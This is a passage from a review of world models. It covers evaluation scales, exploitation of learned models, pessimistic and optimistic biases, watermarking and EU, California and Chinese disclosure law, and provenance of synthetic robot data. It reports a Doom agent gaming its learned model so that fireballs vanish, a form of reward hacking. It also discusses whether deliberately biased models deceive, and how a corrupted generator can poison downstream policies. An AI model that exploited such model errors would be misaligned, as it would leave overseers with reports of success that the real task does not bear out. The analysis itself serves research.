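Yu and colleagues place tests of world models on a scale from L0, whether the output looks plausible, to L7, whether the model helps to optimise a policy. Tests of an action's effects usually begin at L4. They place WorldScore, which tests qualities such as camera control and smooth motion, at L0 to L3. They place RoboWM-Bench, which converts generated videos into robot actions and checks whether these complete the task, at L4 and L7.

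Yu and colleagues mainly criticize researchers for often claiming more for a model than their tests can establish. A paper may present a model as a tool for choosing robot actions but report only image quality scores as evidence. Yu and colleagues accept, however, that image quality can sometimes correlate with usefulness for decisions.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of world models' videos with people's scores for the same models. The researchers ran robot policies in closed loop inside world models that more than 100 teams had submitted to a competition. People then scored each full run 2 or 3 if the model predicted the right outcome and 0 or 1 if it didn't, giving the higher score in each case if the video was good. Across submissions, a measure of whether objects keep their appearance had the strongest correlation with these scores, at 0.88. Background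 stability had a correlation of −0.45, which the researchers explain by noting that a video in which nothing moves has a very stable background. A vision-language model's ratings of physical interaction were also useless as a guide, with a correlation of −0.11.

This suggests that some easily computed image scores can help developers discard bad models early. But part of the 0.88 is built into the method, since good-looking videos earn points. Short clips can also be misleading, because several models that began well drifted badly over 40 seconds.

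Comparisons of success rates are high on the ladder, but researchers can still claim too much from them. In all the robot studies above, developers tested their own models and chose the tasks and the baselines. The tasks were also familiar. PlayWorld's training data came from play with the same sets of objects the policies later handled. For each set of simulated tasks, *GroundedDream* used 2,500 runs of the initial policy to train and validate a world model. Those runs alone would measure that policy's average success rate to within about two percentage points, so the model saves trials only when researchers use it to evaluate later policies. These may behave differently from the recorded one, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may then be less reliable.

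DreamTrue came first in the world-model track of the AgiBot World Challenge 2026, where the organisers scored visual quality, scene consistency and how well the robot followed its commands. None of these scores measures whether a model's predictions can be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

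## Experiments on policies optimised inside a model

In the best-known case of model exploitation, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned version of the video game Doom (*World Models*, 2018). Monsters across a room shoot fireballs, and the agent scores one point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The world model learned from 10,000 games played by a random policy. One network compressed each image into 64 numbers, and another predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The agent's controller had only 1,088 parameters, compared with about six million in the world model. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller to maximise survival inside the model.

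In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that kept the model's monsters from firing during some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the agent could move in a way that made the fireball vanish. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that nobody can put out fireballs in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought the agent found such tricks easily because its controller received the model's hidden state, which is like reading a game engine's memory as well as its screen.

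Their remedy was to make the model more random. It predicts a mixture of possible next states, such as one where a monster fires and one where it doesn't. A setting called the temperature controls how the program samples from this mixture. At 1, it samples from the distribution the model learned. Lower values favour the likeliest outcomes, and higher values make unlikely ones more common. These are the average survival times:

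| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| *Random policy* | | *210* |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agent scored far higher in the model than in the real game, where it did slightly worse than a random policy. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the model never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy got a nearly perfect score and the evolutionary algorithm had little to select on. The gap at that temperature therefore didn't come from the agent learning to exploit the model.

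The best real score came at a temperature of 1.15, which made the model more random than its training data justified. At 1.30 the average score was lower, but the standard deviation fell from 556 steps to 139.

### Predicted and received returns

Newer studies measure the gap between the return a model predicts and the return the agent receives. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) measures it for a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. The planner takes five action sequences from a learned policy and adjusts each one slightly to raise its predicted return. It carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Over three training runs with ten test episodes each, the gap was small. Spieler and Behnke attribute this to the short planning horizon, 15 steps in this version, and the constant replanning, which limits how far errors can build up. They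 ran this test only on the pendulum, and they acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate. They also found that an existing planner's value estimates on a harder task, making a simulated dog run, were too high early in training and too low at the end.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found a larger and steadier gap. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering hazards, using a world model learned from logged data. Younger compared four planners:

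- MPPI and CEM draw many random action sequences and refine the best ones.
- SCP improves one plan by solving a series of simplified versions of the problem.
- SCP+MPPI does the same but can start from a plan that MPPI has found.

All four predicted higher returns than the robot received. The average excess was 2.05 to 2.19 at a horizon of 10 steps, 2.20 to 2.44 at 20 steps, and 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. For comparison, SCP+MPPI received a total return of about 2.3 per episode at the two longer horizons.

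Younger attributes this optimism to the value function, which estimates the return beyond the planning horizon. Training gives a weight of 0.7 to errors where the estimate is too low and 0.3 to errors where it is too high. Suppose half the logged actions in some state were worth 0 and half were worth 10. The average is 5, but the fitted value $V$ satisfies

$$0.7\,(10 - V) = 0.3\,V,$$

so $V = 7$. The purpose is to approximate what a planner could earn by choosing better actions than the logs contain, without estimating the value of actions that nobody tried. If the differences between actions are real, the planner can earn the extra 2 points. If they are errors in the estimates, it can't.

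The gap hardly varied with how the planners searched. It would probably have varied more if they had created the optimism by finding errors in the model, so most of the gap was probably there before the search began. But the comparison can't rule out that all four planners exploited the same errors to a similar extent. Measuring the gap for randomly chosen plans would help to settle this.

The same model was much better at predicting danger. It also estimated the distance to the nearest hazard, which the planners used in a safety condition. For all planners except plain SCP, a violation soon followed in about 1 in 2,000 steps when the plan met the condition and about 1 in 30 when it didn't. SCP+MPPI still violated the safety rules in 21% of episodes in Younger's main comparison, mostly after plans that failed the condition, because the robot had no fallback.

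### Why small gaps are compatible with the theorems

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when the set of policies is large, nearly every imperfect model ranks some pair of them wrongly. The gap between a policy's predicted and actual return doesn't show whether the ranking is right. A model can overrate every policy by the same large amount and still rank them all correctly, or it can reverse the order of two nearly equal policies with only small errors in their returns.

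At a temperature of 0.10, the Doom agent survived almost 1,900 steps longer in the model than in the actual game. A model that gave every policy the full 2,100 steps would also overestimate survival, but it would be trivial and therefore unexploitable by the theorem's definition. At a temperature of 1.15, the model underestimated the agent's real survival by 174 steps and still produced the best agent.

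The theorem also covers every policy in the set, while the experiments measure only plans that an agent carried out. In *Beyond Conservatism*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the simulation lemma, the standard bound on how far a policy's predicted and real values can differ. Their version uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy encounters in reality, instead of the worst error anywhere. A model can be completely wrong about an action without affecting this bound if the policy never takes that action. Spieler and Behnke's planner makes only small changes to actions from a learned policy, so it tends to stay where the model has data. This is also why practice inside an imperfect model can improve a real robot's performance, as it did in the *GroundedDream* trials.

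A more direct test for exploitation is to search harder in the same model and see whether real performance falls. Younger gave MPPI and CEM 128 times as many action sequences. On the simpler of two tasks, MPPI's real return rose from 0.87 to 1.15, with almost no change in violations. CEM's return fell from 0.98 to 0.94, and its violation rate rose from 18% to 26%. The CEM result is consistent with exploitation, but with about 120 episodes per condition it could easily be chance.

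### Pessimism

Designers often try to prevent exploitation by making a planner expect less where the model is unreliable. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from logged data, leaves the predicted next state alone and subtracts a penalty from the reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a).$$

Here $u$ is an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions differ. Suppose three models predict that grasp A succeeds 69%, 70% and 71% of the time, and that grasp B succeeds 55%, 75% and 95% of the time. B has the higher average, 75% against 70%. With a penalty equal to the standard deviation, B's score drops to about 59% and A's to about 69%, so the robot chooses A.

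RAMBO, a method from 2022, makes the model itself pessimistic. It fits the model to the logs while pushing down the predicted return of the current policy. Fitting the logs keeps the predictions close to the truth where there are plenty of records, but where there are few, the model can predict a dropped mug and still fit the logs almost as well.

Pessimism can greatly reduce performance if the uncertainty estimate is poor. Spieler and Behnke added a penalty to TD-MPC2, an existing planner, and its average score on eight simulated humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166. Almost all of the drop came from one task, reaching for a point in space, which fell from 5,037 to 399. This may be because their penalty multiplies the average value estimate by the disagreement between estimates, so doubling every reward doubles the predicted return but quadruples the penalty. Reaching has much larger rewards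 than the other tasks, so the same penalty setting may have been far too strong for it. With BMPC, a related planner, the penalty improved five of the eight scores but again lowered the score for reaching.

Disagreement does carry some information. In the running-dog task, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns, with rank correlations between −0.80 and −0.93. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of the value error, between 0.46 and 0.68.

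Caution also affects what the model can learn later. Chen and colleagues point out that a cautious policy avoids uncertain situations, so when the same policy collects new data, the model gets few examples of those situations. The robot in the example above will keep choosing grasp A, and the three models' predictions about B will continue to differ.

### Optimism

When a model underestimates how well an action works, the error can last indefinitely because the robot avoids that action. Suppose grasp A really works 60% of the time and grasp B 70%, but after a few unlucky attempts the model predicts 40% for B. The robot always uses A, so the model becomes very accurate about A and its prediction for B is never corrected. An overestimate tends to be corrected through use. If the model had predicted 90% for B, the robot would have tried B and found that it worked less often than predicted.

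*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) uses this asymmetry to encourage exploration. It builds on a 1982 method by Kumar and Becker that chooses the model with the highest total of its fit to the data plus a small multiple $\alpha$ of the best return possible in that model. Kumar and Becker proved that the robot's policy approaches the best one if $\alpha$ shrinks to zero more slowly than one divided by the number of observations.

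Mete and colleagues adapt this to large neural networks by adding a term to the world model's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = -\alpha \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \log p(s_{\ell+1} \mid s_\ell, a_\ell) \;-\; \eta \sum_\ell H\big(p(\cdot \mid s_\ell, a_\ell)\big).$$

The sums run over the steps of an imagined rollout. The advantage $A_\ell$ is positive when the rollout turns out better than the value function predicted from that point. Lowering the loss makes transitions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The entropy $H$, weighted by $\eta$, rewards the model for assigning probability to a range of outcomes.

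The tilt is strongest where data are scarce. Take a simplified case with a single grasp, where a success earns one point and the robot's records show 60% successes. If these records make up a share $w$ of all the data, the model chooses the probability $p$ that maximises

$$w\left[0.6 \log p + 0.4 \log(1-p)\right] + \alpha p.$$

Mete and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.0001. The model predicts 60.2% if the grasp accounts for one record in a hundred, and 77.5% if it accounts for one in ten thousand.

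The tests covered 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. Scores were scaled so that random play is 0% and a human player's score is 100%. The average for DreamerV3, a standard world-model agent, rose from 97% to 153%. Two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 97% of that gain. In Krull the mean score doubled but the median fell, so a few very good runs explain the improvement. In Up N Down the median rose from 14,185 to 51,325. Of the other 24 games, 12 improved, 11 got worse and one stayed at zero. The average for a second agent, STORM, rose from 76% to 81%.

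The method was designed for games with rare rewards, where the evidence is mixed. On Private Eye, the optimistic agent's mean score was nearly twice DreamerV3's, both in the short test and after 40 million samples, but in the short test the median was 100 for both agents. Optimism also helped in two simulated control tasks with rare rewards. In one of them, an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gave poor results, so the bias has to be mild. Mete and colleagues kept $\alpha$ constant in their main experiments, so the bias never fades, although Kumar and Becker's proof requires it to. They acknowledge that a constant $\alpha$ is probably too simple.

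### Whether a useful bias is dishonest

An optimistic model trains its policy on predictions that its developers know to be too favourable. Output is deceptive if training selected it for the false belief it causes, and these methods come close to meeting that definition. The optimistic loss favours outcomes because they have a high value, and the developers add it for its effect on the policy. RAMBO does this more directly, by training the model to lower the policy's predicted return. Calling this deception requires treating an inaccurate value estimate as a belief, and a policy network may not have beliefs in any ordinary sense. The developers do have beliefs, but they know about the bias and so aren't misled by it.

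This supports the view that a known and disclosed bias is a design choice. People set a clock five minutes fast so that they leave on time, and nobody in the house is deceived. Every trained model has errors, and it helps to know their direction. For example, if a pessimistic penalty is always at least as large as the error it covers, the predicted return is a lower bound on the real one. Optimism is also useful, because a model that accurately fits the robot's records may never lead it to try the better grasp.

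One reason to keep predictions and caution separate is that people might use the model for other purposes. Suppose the owner changes the reward so that the robot earns a point for dropping mugs. An optimistic model trained with this reward will predict more slips, even though the mugs and grippers have not changed. Its predictions now depend on what the owner wants as well as on the evidence, so they fail Bengio's standard of honesty. With MOPO, the same change would alter the scores but not the predicted slips.

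Disclosure doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone who knows that $\alpha$ is 0.0001 still can't turn 77.5% back into 60% without knowing how much data the model had on that grasp. Disclosure also covers only the biases that developers chose. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can cause a world model to mislead an agent too.

Chen and colleagues show that separation can work. They train one world model to fit the data, with no deliberate bias, and use it to train two policies that imitate an expert. The main policy loses reward where the model is uncertain. The second, an explorer, gains reward for uncertainty, but only in situations from which the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour. The explorer controls 150 steps of a 500-step training episode, in short bursts, and only the main policy is used after training. Compared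 with an earlier method that has the same cautious policy but no explorer, this method raised success in a maze from 41% to 100% and the average return of a simulated walker from 421 to 594, but lowered success at pressing a handle from 75% to 70%. Prediction errors along the expert's paths fell in six of eight tasks. A model with a built-in bias could not have served both policies, because the main policy needed pessimism and the explorer needed optimism.

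MOPO keeps its penalty separate from the world model, but a policy trained with that penalty still learns values that are too low for uncertain actions. An engineer who sees only those values is no better informed than with RAMBO, which builds the bias into the model. With MOPO, however, the engineer can go back to the unpenalised predictions or change the penalty without retraining the world model. This matters most when several teams share a model, or when the model that trains a policy is also used to judge whether that policy is safe. A built-in bias seems harmless in a model that trains one game-playing agent and is then thrown away.

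## Laws, product documents and tests on disclosing generated content

Someone who receives a world model's output may want to know whether a model generated it, which parts a camera recorded and which the model filled in, and how likely the prediction is to be right. Current laws and products deal almost entirely with the first question.

The right form of disclosure also depends on who or what receives it. An "AI-generated" caption informs a person, but to a robot policy that learns from images it is just a patch of bright pixels. A policy or planner needs the information in a form its program can use, such as a probability or a field in a data file.

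### Watermarks and signed metadata

An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the content itself. In a simple version, a program uses a secret key to assign each pixel a random sign $w_i$, either +1 or −1. It then makes the pixel brighter or darker by a small amount $\delta$ according to the sign. A detector with the same key multiplies each pixel's brightness by its sign and averages the results. If $x_i$ is the original brightness, measured from the image's average, the detector gets

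$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(x_i + \delta w_i) = \delta + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i.$$

The last term is close to zero because the signs are unrelated to the picture. For a million pixels whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 on a scale from 0 to 255, it is typically about 0.05. A shift of one brightness level is too small for most people to notice, but the detector can pick it up easily because it is about 20 times the standard deviation of that term.

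Newer systems often train two neural networks together. One hides a short message in the image, and the other learns to read it after ordinary edits such as cropping and compression. Suppose the message has 48 bits and the detector reports a watermark when at least 41 match. An unmarked image passes this test by chance about three times in ten million, so a platform that checks a billion unmarked images would wrongly flag about 300. If editing flips each bit with 10% probability, the detector still recognises 90% of marked images, but at 20% it recognises only 23%. Lowering the threshold would catch more marked images but cause more false alarms.

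A watermark can survive heavy cropping. In *The Stable Signature* (2023), Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues built a watermark into an image generator. After they cropped images to 10% of their content, the detector still identified more than 90% of them, with a false alarm rate below one in a million. This result covers only cropped still images, so it doesn't show how well a watermark survives in a compressed robot video.

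Signed metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content. The best-known standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group that develops it. In outline, it works like this:

1. The generator's software computes a hash of the content, a short code that changes if any part of the content changes.
2. The software writes a manifest that contains the hash and statements about the file, such as which program made it.
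3. The company signs the manifest with a private key.
4. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, then recompute the hash to check that the content is the same.

The signature shows who made the statements and that nobody has altered them since, but not whether they are true. A manifest can hold much more detail than a watermark, but it may disappear when a program converts the file to another format, while a watermark stays in the pixels.

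The EU's voluntary code of practice on generated content therefore calls for both in most cases. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, no single method counts as reliable enough. Companies must also test their detectors and, according to the law firm PLMJ, show low error rates on varied samples that include both their own and other companies' content.

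Some makers of world models and video generators already use these methods. In March 2025, NVIDIA announced that videos from the hosted version of its Cosmos world models would carry SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. The announcement leaves open whether videos would also carry the watermark when a robotics company runs the downloadable model on its own computers. When OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2 in September 2025, it said that videos would carry a visible watermark and C2PA metadata.

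About 190 organisations had signed the EU code by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft signed the part for companies that provide generators. Signing commits a company to the code's measures, but it doesn't show which marks a particular product uses.

### The legal position in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format and offer people a way to detect the mark. Organisations that use such systems to make deepfakes must also tell viewers that the content is artificial. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits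 for small companies.

Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) notes that the code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, someone who wants to check a video may have to try several companies' detectors.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which outputs need a mark. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. Article 50 covers audio, images, video and text, and the guidelines define images and video as things that people can see. For world models, this leads to the following results:

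| Output | Does EU law require a mark? |
|---|---|
| Video clip that a customer downloads | Yes |
| Virtual world that is generated live and never saved | Possibly not, if marking isn't feasible and users know that a model generates the world |
| Point cloud or 3D mesh used to make images | No |
| Rollout that passes between programs and that no person sees | No |
| Rollout that only a company's own engineers watch | Possibly not, if it is strictly technical and stays inside the company |
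| Predicted latent vector | No |
| Unaltered recording from a robot's camera | No |

The law requires marks only on text, images, audio and video, so a latent vector, whose numbers nobody can interpret, needs no mark. It is less certain whether rollouts that engineers watch need one. The Commission's examples of strictly technical output include engineering designs and the results of predictive maintenance, and a realistic video of a robot in a kitchen may not count as strictly technical.

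The guidelines also exclude systems that serve only scientific research. Article 50 applies to a complete system even if it has an open-source licence, but it doesn't apply to a downloadable model that is only a component of a system. A company that builds a product around such a model becomes responsible for marking the output.

These exceptions follow from the law's purpose, which is to help people distinguish generated content from other content. Software can detect a machine-readable mark, but the mark is still meant to inform people. The law isn't meant to protect a robot policy from a bad simulation.

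California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires visible and machine-readable disclosures and a public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The National Law Review adds that the disclosures apply to images, video and audio but not to text. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes a statement by the chairs of the working group that wrote the EU code's marking rules, who said that the two sets of rules are aligned.

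California's law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but the state changed it within weeks. A new act, SB 1000, removed this threshold on 30 September and narrowed an exemption for media and entertainment, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). A small company that offers a world generator to the public may therefore have to comply. The law still applies only to systems that are publicly accessible in California, so it doesn't cover a simulator that a robotics company uses only internally.

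China's labelling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require labels that users can notice and file metadata about the content and its provider. Virtual scenes need a label on the opening screen. Online platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata. If they find none but detect other signs of generation, they label the content as suspected to be generated. Like the other two laws, these rules concern services that show content to the public, so they have little bearing on a rollout inside a robot's planner.

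### Synthetic content and wrong content

A driving model can generate a realistic video of a crash that never happened, and someone could pass it off as news. A watermark can help with this problem. *Data-hungry World Models* (Chatellier, 2026), an article from the French data protection authority's research lab, cites researchers who expect world models to make generated content even harder to detect. The article separately warns that a single prediction error in a vehicle or robot could lead to an accident, which a watermark would not prevent.

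A planner compares rollouts that all come from a model, so every rollout would carry the same mark. If $G$ means "a model generated this", then $G$ is true of every option, and

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid G) = P(\text{wrong}).$$

The planner therefore can't use the mark to distinguish a rollout in which the mug correctly slips from one in which it wrongly stays in the gripper. Article 50 requires marking methods to be "reliable", but the Commission defines this as the ability to identify generated content accurately, so even a perfectly reliable mark can appear on a video in which a ball rolls uphill.

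A missing mark is also weak evidence that content is real or trustworthy. The Commission doesn't require companies to mark content they generated before 2 August 2026. And a genuine recording can mislead, as with the stolen diamond, where the camera films a screen that a thief has put in front of it.

California's law also sets requirements for companies that make cameras and other recording devices. If cameras signed their recordings, people could confirm that footage was real instead of looking for marks on everything else, although the signature would show only where the footage came from.

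### Observed and filled-in parts

Many generated scenes are partly real. In an example from World Labs, its Atlas model produces an aerial view of a property from ground-level photographs. With one photograph, the garden is accurate and the model makes up everything else. With a second, the cottage beside the garden is accurate too, but the main house is still made up. According to the company, adding a third photograph, which shows the house, makes the whole scene accurate.

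An "AI-generated" label would be correct for all three videos, but a house buyer, or a drone planning a route around the house, couldn't use it to work out which walls the model made up.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, content that mixes human and generated material counts as synthetic, and providers don't have to keep a full history of where each part came from. According to Freshfields, an early draft of the EU's labelling code would have required labels to distinguish "fully AI-generated" from "AI-assisted" content, but the final version dropped the requirement. It offers optional icons for fully generated and modified content, which describe the whole item rather than its parts.

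A more useful disclosure would be a mask that records, for each pixel, whether an input photograph showed that surface. A program could compute this from the camera positions and the shape of the scene, although errors in the estimated shape would cause errors in the mask. For a rollout, the mask would also need to record when each surface was photographed, because even if a camera recorded a parked car three seconds ago, the car's position in the next frame is still a prediction.

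The mask wouldn't show how certain each prediction is. A model might fill in the hidden back wall of a shed, but that wall almost certainly exists. A ball balanced on a ridge may be in full view, yet nobody can tell which way it will fall. A planner needs information about both whether a camera recorded something and how likely the prediction about it is to be right.

### Confidence by region

A video generator normally produces every part of a frame with the same apparent confidence. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained video models to estimate their confidence separately for small regions of each frame. The idea is to ask how likely a predicted region is to be close to what a camera would record. If $\hat z_i$ is the prediction for region $i$, $z_i$ the recorded value and $\varepsilon$ a chosen tolerance, the confidence should be

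$$c_i = P\big(|\hat z_i - z_i| \leq \varepsilon\big).$$

Mei and colleagues trained the confidence estimates with strictly proper scoring rules, so if the image of a gripper's fingertip is within the tolerance in seven out of ten similar cases, a model scores best on average by reporting 70% confidence. The models make the estimates in their compressed latent space, which takes less computation than working with pixels. The method then converts the estimates into a heat map over the image, so an engineer can see which parts to distrust.

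The researchers tested the method on two large sets of robot recordings, Bridge and DROID, and on a real robot. The estimates were well calibrated on familiar data and helped detect situations unlike those in training. An engineer could use such a map to notice when an object seems to rise with a gripper that missed it, the error that inflated predicted success rates in robot comparisons.

However, a heat map can't replace multiple rollouts. Suppose a mug is equally likely to fall to the left or to the right. A map could correctly show a 50% chance of the mug ending up on each side, but a planner that treated the two sides as independent would infer a 25% chance of two mugs and a 25% chance of none. Repeated rollouts from a good model would show that the mug ends up on exactly one side, which the map leaves out.

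A single number also doesn't show why a model is uncertain. A model may give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because coin flips are random, or give an unfamiliar gripper a 50% chance of holding a mug because the model has no relevant data. More recordings would improve only the gripper prediction. An engineer deciding whether to collect data or add a safety margin needs to know which case applies.

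### Unsupported premises

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that a world model used where safety matters should disclose more than probabilities. They propose a "risk-informed world model", which would have to meet three conditions:

- It predicts the consequences of actions, including whether the system could recover from a mistake.
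- Its training takes account of which information could change a decision.
- It exposes its uncertainty and any unsupported premises to the safety system that checks its output.

A premise here is an assumption behind the prediction, such as that the road is dry or the camera image is up to date. The safety system might rely on a braking distance that is valid only on dry roads. If the world model's output marks the dry-road premise as unconfirmed, the safety system can reject a manoeuvre it would otherwise have allowed.

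The main example is a car that has to turn left across a pedestrian crossing with its view partly blocked. An empty crossing is the most likely future, but a pedestrian may step out from behind the obstacle. The car can turn, change its timing, creep forward to see more, wait, or give up the turn. The model should therefore report that part of the crossing is hidden, even if its best prediction is that nobody is there.

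Calibration isn't enough. Suppose a car makes 1,000 left turns. In 50 of them a parked van hides part of the crossing, and in five of those a pedestrian steps out from behind it. A model that doesn't represent hidden areas could predict a 0.5% risk on every turn and be perfectly calibrated, since five in 1,000 is 0.5%. A better model predicts a 10% risk when there is a van and no risk otherwise. If the car waits whenever the predicted risk exceeds 5%, it will wait on the 50 turns with a van when using the better model, but never when using the first.

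Ma and colleagues conclude that information about hidden areas has to be in the model's representation from the start. Neither a risk score added afterwards nor better calibration can recover what the model has left out.

Adding more examples of danger makes danger look more common than it is. If a developer repeats the five pedestrian records 20 times each, they make up 100 of 1,095 records, or about 9%. The model may learn to detect pedestrians better, but it will also predict them far too often unless the developer corrects the probabilities afterwards. Ma and colleagues say this recalibration is necessary.

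They also suggest a way to decide which uncertainties are worth reporting, since a street scene contains thousands. An engineer removes one possible future from the model's predictions, reassigns its probability to the others by a stated rule, and checks whether the preferred action changes. Removing the hidden pedestrian might change "wait" to "turn", which would make that uncertainty worth reporting, while removing a possible change in the sky's colour wouldn't affect the decision.

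The proposal is a research plan without experiments, and its hardest requirement may be impossible to meet in full because a model can't identify a hazard it has no way to represent. The model can output a description of its training and test conditions, and a separate monitor can check whether those conditions still hold. The monitor would detect snow if a car's model had been trained only in dry weather, but it could miss a new kind of vehicle on an ordinary sunny street.

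### Generated trajectories in robot training data

For machines, a label that marks data as model-generated is most useful before training, because a dataset may mix real and generated trajectories and a developer may need to treat them differently. A planner gains nothing from the label, since every rollout carries it.

Generated data is already a major part of robot training. World Labs reports in *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) that robots learned complex manipulation tasks with "zero real-world training data". Its engineers record a real robot, its surroundings and demonstrations of a task, then reconstruct them as a simulation. They vary the objects, clutter, lighting, physics and camera position to produce thousands of versions. The policy trains only on these versions, but the simulation depends on the real recordings. If those recordings understate how slippery a box is,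 the error can affect the simulated versions.

A single disclosure label is therefore too crude for a trajectory, whose parts can come from different sources. When researchers replay a robot's recorded commands in a world model, the actions are real and the images are generated. When developers alter the commands, neither the actions nor the images come from a real run. The success label may come from a person, a simulator or another model. A useful record would list the source of each part, the version of the generator, and the real recording the trajectory started from.

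Without such a record, errors can pass from one generation of models to the next. Suppose a mug slips in 30% of real grasps, and every world model turns half of the slips in its training data into successes. A model trained on real recordings then shows slips 15% of the time. If a developer unknowingly mixes its output with an equal number of real recordings, the mixed dataset contains 22.5% slips, and a model trained on it shows slips only about 11% of the time. If the developer keeps replacing the generated half with the newest model's output, the dataset settles at 20% slips. If each new model instead trained only on the previous model's output, the rate would fall from 15% to 7.5% and then 3.75%.

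The real recordings limit the damage in this example only if the developer can identify them. With good records, the developer could train the world model on real recordings alone and still use generated trajectories to train policies. The developer could also keep generated trajectories out of test sets, because a new model tested on them would score better for repeating an old model's mistakes.

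Deliberate tampering can spread in the same way. In *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn that one corrupted generator can produce many corrupted trajectories, which then affect policies never exposed to the original attack. They list trustworthy records of where feedback came from as one of the security properties such systems need. The Scientist AI design, which records most text as somebody's claim, depends on similar records.

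Watermarks can help developers who collect video from the internet, because a detector can filter out marked clips. Chatellier notes that V-JEPA 2 needed more than a million hours of video. If 2% of a collection that size were generated, a detector that found 90% of the generated video would still leave 2,000 hours of it. The detector would also miss clips from generators that don't add a watermark it can read.

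Robot datasets are harder to check in this way. EU law doesn't require marks on trajectories that only programs read, and a model that predicts latent vectors produces no pixels to watermark. Software that crops video, changes its format or converts it into training examples may also drop the metadata. The simplest solution is for whoever generates the data to record its source in the dataset and make sure later processing keeps that record. If engineers then discover that one version of a generator made wet glasses too easy to grip, they can find the trajectories it produced, remove them and retrain the affected policies.

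## How surveys, standards and official bodies use the word

Surveys, standards and policy documents are useful evidence of what a field agrees on, because they cover more than their writers' own work. Surveys of world models differ widely in terminology but less on safety. Official documents are mostly about whether a simulation is accurate enough for a particular use, which is a separate question from whether a model is aligned.

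### Competing uses of "alignment"

Pu and colleagues call a model aligned when its outcomes have the right probabilities. Ma and colleagues, who built the robot evaluator GigaWorld-1, call the correlation between policies' predicted and real success rates a "key alignment measure". A model could do well on this measure and still have the wrong probabilities. Bai and colleagues apply "alignment" to human values in a simulated society.

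*Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026) uses "alignment" to mean making a video more physically plausible while the model generates it. V-JEPA 2 scores several candidate videos during denoising, and the program steers generation toward the high-scoring ones. This method won a 2025 competition based on Physics-IQ with a score of 62.64%.

Improving alignment in this sense can worsen it in Pu and colleagues' sense. Suppose a generator's videos show heads and tails equally often, but the scorer gives heads a slightly higher score for appearance. If the program generates eight videos and keeps the one with the highest score, it will show tails only when all eight are tails. The share of heads rises from 50% to $1 - 0.5^8$, or 99.6%.

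Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, Two Physical Stories*, use the word in two ways. A video is externally aligned if it agrees with a physics simulator or a known equation, and internally aligned if it agrees with what the same model predicts in text. They tested Cosmos 3 Super, which can produce both text and video, on simple scenes such as a cube on a ramp. When they asked for text predictions, all 22 answers were correct. They then generated eight videos for each of 20 settings, with prompts that gave physical values such as the friction but not the outcome. These are the results for the settings in which their program could measure the motion:

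| Scene | Videos with the correct result |
|---|---|
| Ball dropped onto a pedestal | 1 of 24 |
| Cube that should slide down a ramp | 0 of 24 |
| Cube that should stay on a ramp | 24 of 24 |
| Cube pushed across a table | 2 of 40 |
| Swinging pendulum | 0 of 32 |

The one perfect score is misleading because the cube on the ramp stayed in place at every friction value, so it was right whenever it was supposed to stay. Describing the outcome in the prompt had more effect than changing the friction value. When a prompt described the slide in detail, with positions at particular times, the cube moved in six of eight videos. When a prompt falsely described the pendulum as hanging still, it swung in three of eight videos, compared with six or seven when the prompt was correct.

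Because the text predictions were right, the wrong videos were misaligned both internally and externally. If the text had been wrong, a video could have matched it and been internally aligned but externally misaligned. Correct text doesn't help a planner that uses only the video.

### What the surveys agree on

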